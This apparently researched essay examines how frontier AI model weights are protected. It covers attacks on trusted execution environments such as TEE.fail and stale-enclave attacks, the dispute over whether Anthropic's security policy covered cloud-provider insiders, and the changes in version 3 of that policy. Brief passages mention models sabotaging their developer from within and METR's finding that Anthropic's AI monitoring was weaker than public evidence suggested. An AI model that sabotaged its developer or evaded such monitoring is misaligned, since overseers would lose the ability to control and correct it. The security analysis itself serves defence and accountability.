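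Large companies have found it difficult to make their builds fully reproducible. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from late 2025, notes that neither Apple nor Meta had done so for the systems that process users' private data. Trail of Bits, a security firm that reviewed Meta's system, rated this a high-severity problem there because changing a single instruction could create a back door.

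If a developer replaces a flawed TEE program but forgets to remove the old version from the KMS's approved list, an attacker can still start the old version. It will produce a genuine attestation, and the attacker can then use the known flaw to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack ("enclave" is another word for a TEE).

Such systems failed in two incidents in November 2026. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a breach at Phala, a company that runs models only in TEEs. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, another such company, an attacker ran malicious code inside the TEE by exploiting a flaw in the open-source software that serves the models. Volunteer reviewers had reported in August that the software's control functions required no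 password, but they missed the two flaws that the attacker combined. The whitepaper had warned about debug modes and flawed software inside the TEE 17 months before the incidents.

### Attackers who can touch the machine

The whitepaper lists physical attacks among the risks that a developer inherits from the hardware. Four months after it came out, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated such an attack, called TEE.fail. It uses a small device to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The traffic is encrypted, but SC Media explains that Intel and AMD use a deterministic method, so the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. The researchers used these patterns to recover secret keys. The Hacker News (2025) reported that these sometimes included the keys that fully updated machines use to sign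 attestations.

Someone who steals an attestation key can defeat the procedure for releasing the weights. They can sign a statement that an approved TEE is running when there is no TEE, and include their own public key. The KMS will then send them the decryption key. Nvidia's protection also fails, because it depends on the main processor's TEE. The researchers showed that an attacker could run AI workloads with no protection while still passing Nvidia's checks.

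*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* puts the cost of the hardware used in the 2025 attacks, including TEE.fail, at under $1,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that TEE.fail takes three minutes. The attacker must also control the core of the operating system, which would be a serious obstacle for an intruder but not for the machine's owner, who already controls it.

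TEE.fail works on the type of memory used in newer servers. Two similar attacks from shortly before, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on an older type, so buying newer servers might have protected a customer from them. According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD both published advisories, but SC Media reported that neither planned a fix. Chipmakers mostly design TEEs to withstand malicious software and don't promise to stop physical attacks.

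That is a defensible choice for a chipmaker, but it weakens the case for using TEEs to guard dangerous models. RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attacks, and on this evidence Intel's and AMD's chips don't meet that condition on their own. They protect much better against a cloud employee with an administrator's password than against one who can physically tamper with the hardware.

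Guards, cameras and inspections can provide some of the missing protection. Apple, for example, X-rays the circuit boards of its private cloud servers during manufacturing and inspects a sample of them after installation. A lab that rents its servers has to rely on the cloud provider for most of these measures, even though the provider is one of the parties the lab wanted to avoid trusting.

Some attacks do not need physical access. Unmitigated Risk's timeline of TEE flaws lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by studying patterns in encrypted data. Malicious code could also enter the hardware or its software at the supplier, before the cloud company installs them. For SL5, RAND recommends that a developer employ its own experts to look for undiscovered flaws in all these components.

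### Broken ciphers and unprotected copies

The entire design depends on cryptography, which AI models have begun to weaken. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes better attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. The whitepaper lists AES among the ciphers that confidential inference relies on, but the attacks didn't affect any system in use.

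On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to switch their own systems to those standards in several years, but moved the switch up to the first half of 2027. They also said they had tightened security around their most capable models. They named no algorithms, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses affect the encryption of model weights.

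Even so, a thief who copies the encrypted weights today can keep them until someone breaks the cipher or gets into the KMS. The weights lose value as better models come out, but a model that can help build weapons may stay dangerous for a long time.

The whitepaper covers protecting the weights only while the model is answering requests. Training normally happens outside a TEE and leaves an unencrypted copy. A thief who can reach that copy, or a poorly protected backup, has no reason to attack the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted copy once the encrypted one is ready or training inside a TEE as well, though they don't describe how to do the latter. Researchers also need to study and modify a model after training, and destroying the only convenient copy would make that work harder.

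### Has Anthropic built it?

The white paper describes a design, and Anthropic has not publicly said that it protects Claude's weights this way in production. Irregular announced the paper as the result of a research collaboration and "a critical step toward a future" in which developers could deploy models this way. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* guessed that Anthropic was building such a system and gave about 70 percent odds that both Anthropic and OpenAI would launch one by mid-2027. In November 2026, Miller reported that OpenAI was testing private inference, but credited Anthropic only with a white paper.

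Other companies already run such systems, mainly to protect users' data. Apple has extended its private cloud to Google's data centers, where Google Cloud provides the isolation using Intel and Nvidia hardware.

Anthropic has also been moving toward confidential computing. In May 2026, the confidential computing company Opaque Systems named Anthropic as a customer in a press release carried by City AM, but didn't say what Anthropic used its product for. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* that Anthropic acquired the company in October. Opaque's technology uses hardware to protect sensitive data while AI systems work on it, and LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) describes the aim as securing the work of AI agents. Both descriptions concern customers' data more than Claude's weights.

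Claude's ordinary users don't appear to get attestations either. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) says that people who query an AI model today can't check which model answered. Anthropic could still be using TEEs to guard the weights without offering users any proof.

The need for such protection became more pressing on December 2, 2026, when Amazon and Anthropic began offering Claude inside customers' own data centers. The customer provides the building, power and network connection, while Amazon installs and runs the equipment. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reports that Amazon's Nitro system gives Amazon's operators no access to the customer's data and that Anthropic can't access it either, but doesn't explain how the system keeps the weights from the customer. The whitepaper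 uses Nitro in several examples, so Anthropic may be applying parts of the design in these data centers, but neither company has said so.

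## Do Anthropic's protections match its commitments?

On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers the Standard covers, in what it called "a minor revision" to a footnote. Previously, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," such as an employee working secretly for a foreign government. The revision excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state was involved.

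Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as one who has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access to them. Everyone else was a basic insider and stayed in scope. So under two-party control, any engineer who can request access to the weights counts as sophisticated. The second person's approval might still stop such an engineer from stealing the weights, but Anthropic no longer had to show that it would.

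The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. The weapons threat Anthropic had in mind involves many people using an unguarded model, and a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) is more likely than theft to cause that. Anthropic added that only a "relatively small number of employees" might be capable of stealing the weights. For models that automate AI research, it worried mostly about the model sabotaging Anthropic from within, which doesn't require theft either.

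Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wasn't convinced that the number was small. Anthropic hadn't explained what counts as a system that processes weights. If the phrase covers everyone who can work with the weights other than through a locked-down interface, it could include a large share of the technical staff. That would also weaken the promise about outsiders, because criminals often break in by hacking an employee and using their access. Greenblatt added that someone might steal a model for its commercial value and then let it spread. He also noted that ASL-3 security has to last until models reach the next threshold, when they will be much more valuable to thieves.

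Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it couldn't meet the old one. There are innocent explanations, some of which Greenblatt listed. For example, Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that cost too much to keep up. The timing is suspicious, but there is no other public evidence. Greenblatt didn't think the change was dangerous for Opus 4 itself, and considered most other companies' policies worse.

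### Habryka's argument about the cloud companies

Six months later, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking even the narrower version of its policy. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic committed to being highly protected against a list of attackers that includes "corporate espionage teams."
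2. Claude's weights are on servers in ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could get a team physical access to the servers, for instance by having someone alter the access logs or send a new copy of Claude to a different machine.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could probably extract the weights.
5. So Anthropic isn't highly protected against espionage teams at these three companies, and is probably not meeting its commitment.

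Habryka inferred the location of the weights from the many cloud regions in which customers can use Claude. Anthropic's staff didn't dispute this. The claim about executives is more of a guess. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras in these buildings or access logs that the owner couldn't falsify, but he had no inside knowledge of the contracts.

For the fourth step, Habryka cited Anthropic's 2025 whitepaper on confidential inference. Most of the defences it recommends weren't standard practice in data centers, and he took its framing and timing as a sign that Anthropic's providers didn't fully have them yet. That inference is reasonable but indirect, since a company can publish a design after quietly building part of it. The TEE.fail attack, which researchers had published a month earlier, is better evidence that physical access can be enough, but nobody has publicly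 demonstrated such an attack on the machines that run Claude.

One commenter replied that well-run clouds are built to resist this. The security firm NCC Group, for example, reviewed Amazon's Nitro system and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims about it. So an executive can't simply log in and read the weights. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of getting past such barriers. Both can be right, because a system that gives administrators no back door may still be vulnerable to someone who attaches a probe to its memory. Another commenter pointed out that the same companies host top-secret data for the US government. But they do so in special high-security facilities, and Habryka saw no sign that Claude's weights get the same treatment.

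Habryka posted the argument on the day Anthropic announced that Claude was coming to Microsoft's cloud. He suspected that the expansion had made things much worse, since he understood Microsoft's data centers to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's, but he was "really not confident" of it.

### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, created an account to reply. Clinton wrote that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all of its deployment environments and that "cloud environments are no different." Clinton couldn't discuss specific partners but said Anthropic had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named, and agreed that any such exception would have been a violation.

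Habryka asked whether this meant that the cloud companies couldn't extract the weights even if their executives wanted them to. If so, he said, Anthropic was in compliance, though he was skeptical with only Clinton's word to go on. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 14 change addressed the concern and made some comments off the record.

Clinton first argued that the protections apply in the cloud, and then that Anthropic never promised to stop this particular attacker. These two defences are compatible, but together they amount to much less than a yes to Habryka's question.

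Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, made the second defence openly. He wrote that the scenario was out of scope, as the May update made clear, and that he found it far-fetched. He doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable. His main concern at this level of capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and a cloud executive with a stolen copy of Claude adds little to that risk.

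Habryka agreed that a theft was unlikely. He estimated a 50 percent chance, roughly, that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. These are personal guesses, not based on data. The entrepreneur Max Hodak thought the true figure was close to zero, because the theft would be a felony and Microsoft would lose far more than it could gain. Habryka replied that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests with less to gain.

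But his argument doesn't depend on the 6 percent figure. Anthropic committed to being protected against certain kinds of attackers, with no exception for those who probably won't try. If its protections couldn't stop those attackers, it wouldn't have kept the commitment, even if they never tried.

### Who is an insider?

The dispute therefore depends on whether the staff of a cloud company are "insiders." Karnofsky thought so, and cited the definition used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which is based on authorized access rather than employer. He thought this was a natural category because people with authorized access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and Anthropic has its own reasons to keep their number small. Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some security background, and they took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. RAND's report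 is ambiguous. One passage gives company employees as an example of insiders, which implies that there are others, but nearly everywhere else the report mentions only employees.

Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition of an insider covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas Habryka and the others he asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky disagreed and said he didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights. He also said that insiders at Anthropic would outnumber those outside. If each insider had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of trying to steal the weights, the chance of at least one attempt in a year would be about 0.7 percent with 75 insiders and about 22 percent with 2,500.

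Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the footnote referred to "systems that process model weights" instead. If only people authorized to access the weights are insiders, then most data center managers and cloud executives aren't insiders, and Anthropic did promise to be protected against them. If everyone who can access the machines is an insider, then Anthropic made no such promise, but it excluded a great many people at companies that compete with it. Anthropic could resolve this by showing that people without authorization can't get the weights out. Karnofsky guessed that doing so would be quite difficult for such people, but wasn't confident.

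The policy's wording mostly favors Habryka. The same version required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the Standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards, which would be odd if the partner's staff didn't count. Anthropic's explanation of the May change also refers to "employees," probably meaning its own.

However, Habryka was too quick to dismiss another of the Standard's exclusions, which covers the ten or so most capable non-state groups. Habryka said that this theft wouldn't require the secret software flaws that such groups can exploit. But the exclusion depends on what a group is capable of, not on which method it uses, and Google has a well-known team that finds such flaws. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could plausibly be three of the ten. Habryka's better objection is that if they qualify, it becomes hard to keep the list to ten. Neither Clinton nor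 Karnofsky used this exclusion as a defence in public.

Public evidence can settle only part of the argument. Corporate espionage teams were in scope, and the weights are almost certainly in the three companies' data centers. But there isn't enough public information about contracts, monitoring, and how the machines are built to tell whether an executive could get a team to the right machines without anyone at Anthropic noticing, or whether the team could then read the weights. The "probably" in Habryka's title seems about right if "insider" has its ordinary meaning, but an outsider can't establish it.

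Habryka's complaint was that a published policy should mean what it seems to mean. He didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, and he wasn't even sure that good security at Anthropic is good for the world, partly because companies may race less hard if rivals can steal what they build. In order of preference, he proposed an explicit exception for the big cloud companies, a different word for the people Anthropic wanted to exclude, or at least a definition of "insider." Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the point.

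### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped version 2's requirement that Anthropic be highly protected against a list of attackers, without settling whether Anthropic had met it. Anthropic now plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 controls, and it writes in its Roadmap that "we hope and expect" these will still protect it against most attackers. Because it has committed to maintaining the controls rather than to achieving that result, an argument like Habryka's now has little basis.

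The promises about states changed more. In version 2.2, Anthropic had written that a model able to speed up AI progress dramatically would need at least an ASL-4 Security Standard, which would protect the weights from state-level attackers. It hadn't yet worked out the details of that standard. Version 3 has no ASL-4. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

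| What the model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
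| Automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | Ambitious security projects and AI monitoring of internal work | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Protection against capable states now appears only in the right-hand column, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Even the SL4 security recommended there may be too weak. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that no team, including those backed by the most powerful states, should become much more dangerous by stealing the weights. But SL4 is meant to withstand only the routine operations of such states. Stealing a model like that would surely be a top priority for them, and SL5 is the level meant to withstand their top-priority operations.

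Two conditional commitments remain for models that cross this last threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors that will soon have such a model are containing the risk, it will match them, again delaying if necessary. Neither commitment applies in the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor isn't containing the risk.

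Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stops to build better defences while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument against pausing, but it is less convincing about theft, because a company can guard its own weights whatever its rivals do. It applies to security only to the extent that the defences would slow Anthropic down badly, as fully isolated networks might, or that a state could steal an equally good model from another developer, which it could not do if Anthropic's model is the best available.

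Karnofsky (2026) expected the change to upset people. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he described it as a move away from "hard commitments," but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. In May 2025, a commenter discussing Greenblatt's criticism had predicted that Anthropic might do this and cite other companies' weaker precautions as the reason.

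Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, was harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he concluded that Anthropic has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models, since it now promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one. He sympathized with the idea that a company can't know all of its red lines in advance, but thought it a bad sign if it can't name any. By October, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he was calling Anthropic "a frustrating company," with a safety culture he thought relatively strong but still inadequate.

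*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It also says such company frameworks laid the foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. So when Anthropic loosens its framework, it may also change what lawmakers regard as normal.

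Habryka's criticism from November 2025, three months before the rewrite, fits it well. He had long thought the security commitments "unrealistically aggressive," and wanted people to look for ways of governing AI that don't rely on companies holding themselves to their own policies. In Version 3, Anthropic is more candid about what it can achieve, but it also gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

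### Cloud staff under the current policy

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, doesn't mention cloud providers' staff or define "insider." Its recommendation for models that automate AI research refers to "malicious employees and other insiders," which suggests a group wider than employees, but the suggested controls apply to "employees and contractors." The closest it comes to a rule about cloud companies is requiring the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, to review major contracts such as deployment partnerships for consistency with it.

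Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If the cloud companies Google and Microsoft, which also build their own models, joined such a regime, Habryka's scenario would fall outside even the recommendations.

### Who checks from outside

Under the RSP, an outside firm reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year. But the review covers whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, "not substantive outcomes." A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time without checking whether anyone could steal the weights.

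Anthropic must commission a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic thinks its models could cross that threshold as soon as early 2027. Until then, a review happens only if Anthropic chooses one or the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. The reviewers would see nearly everything Anthropic removed from the public version, which would help with a document like the August report, in which Anthropic redacted caveats on six of its ten weight-security controls. But they would judge Anthropic's description of the controls rather than try to break them. Anthropic requires reviewers to have experience evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, but doesn't mention experience in computer security.

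In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers another part of the August report. METR tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. After seeing examples withheld from the public, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review didn't assess protection against theft, but Anthropic wants to use AI monitoring to catch human insiders as well as misbehaving models, so weak monitoring could matter for both.

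Anthropic says it recently committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments can support such access, including who pays the evaluators and how to keep them independent. It hasn't said whether the embedded evaluators will examine weight security. If they do, they could examine the contracts, access logs and server designs that Habryka's argument depends on, without Anthropic revealing them to attackers.
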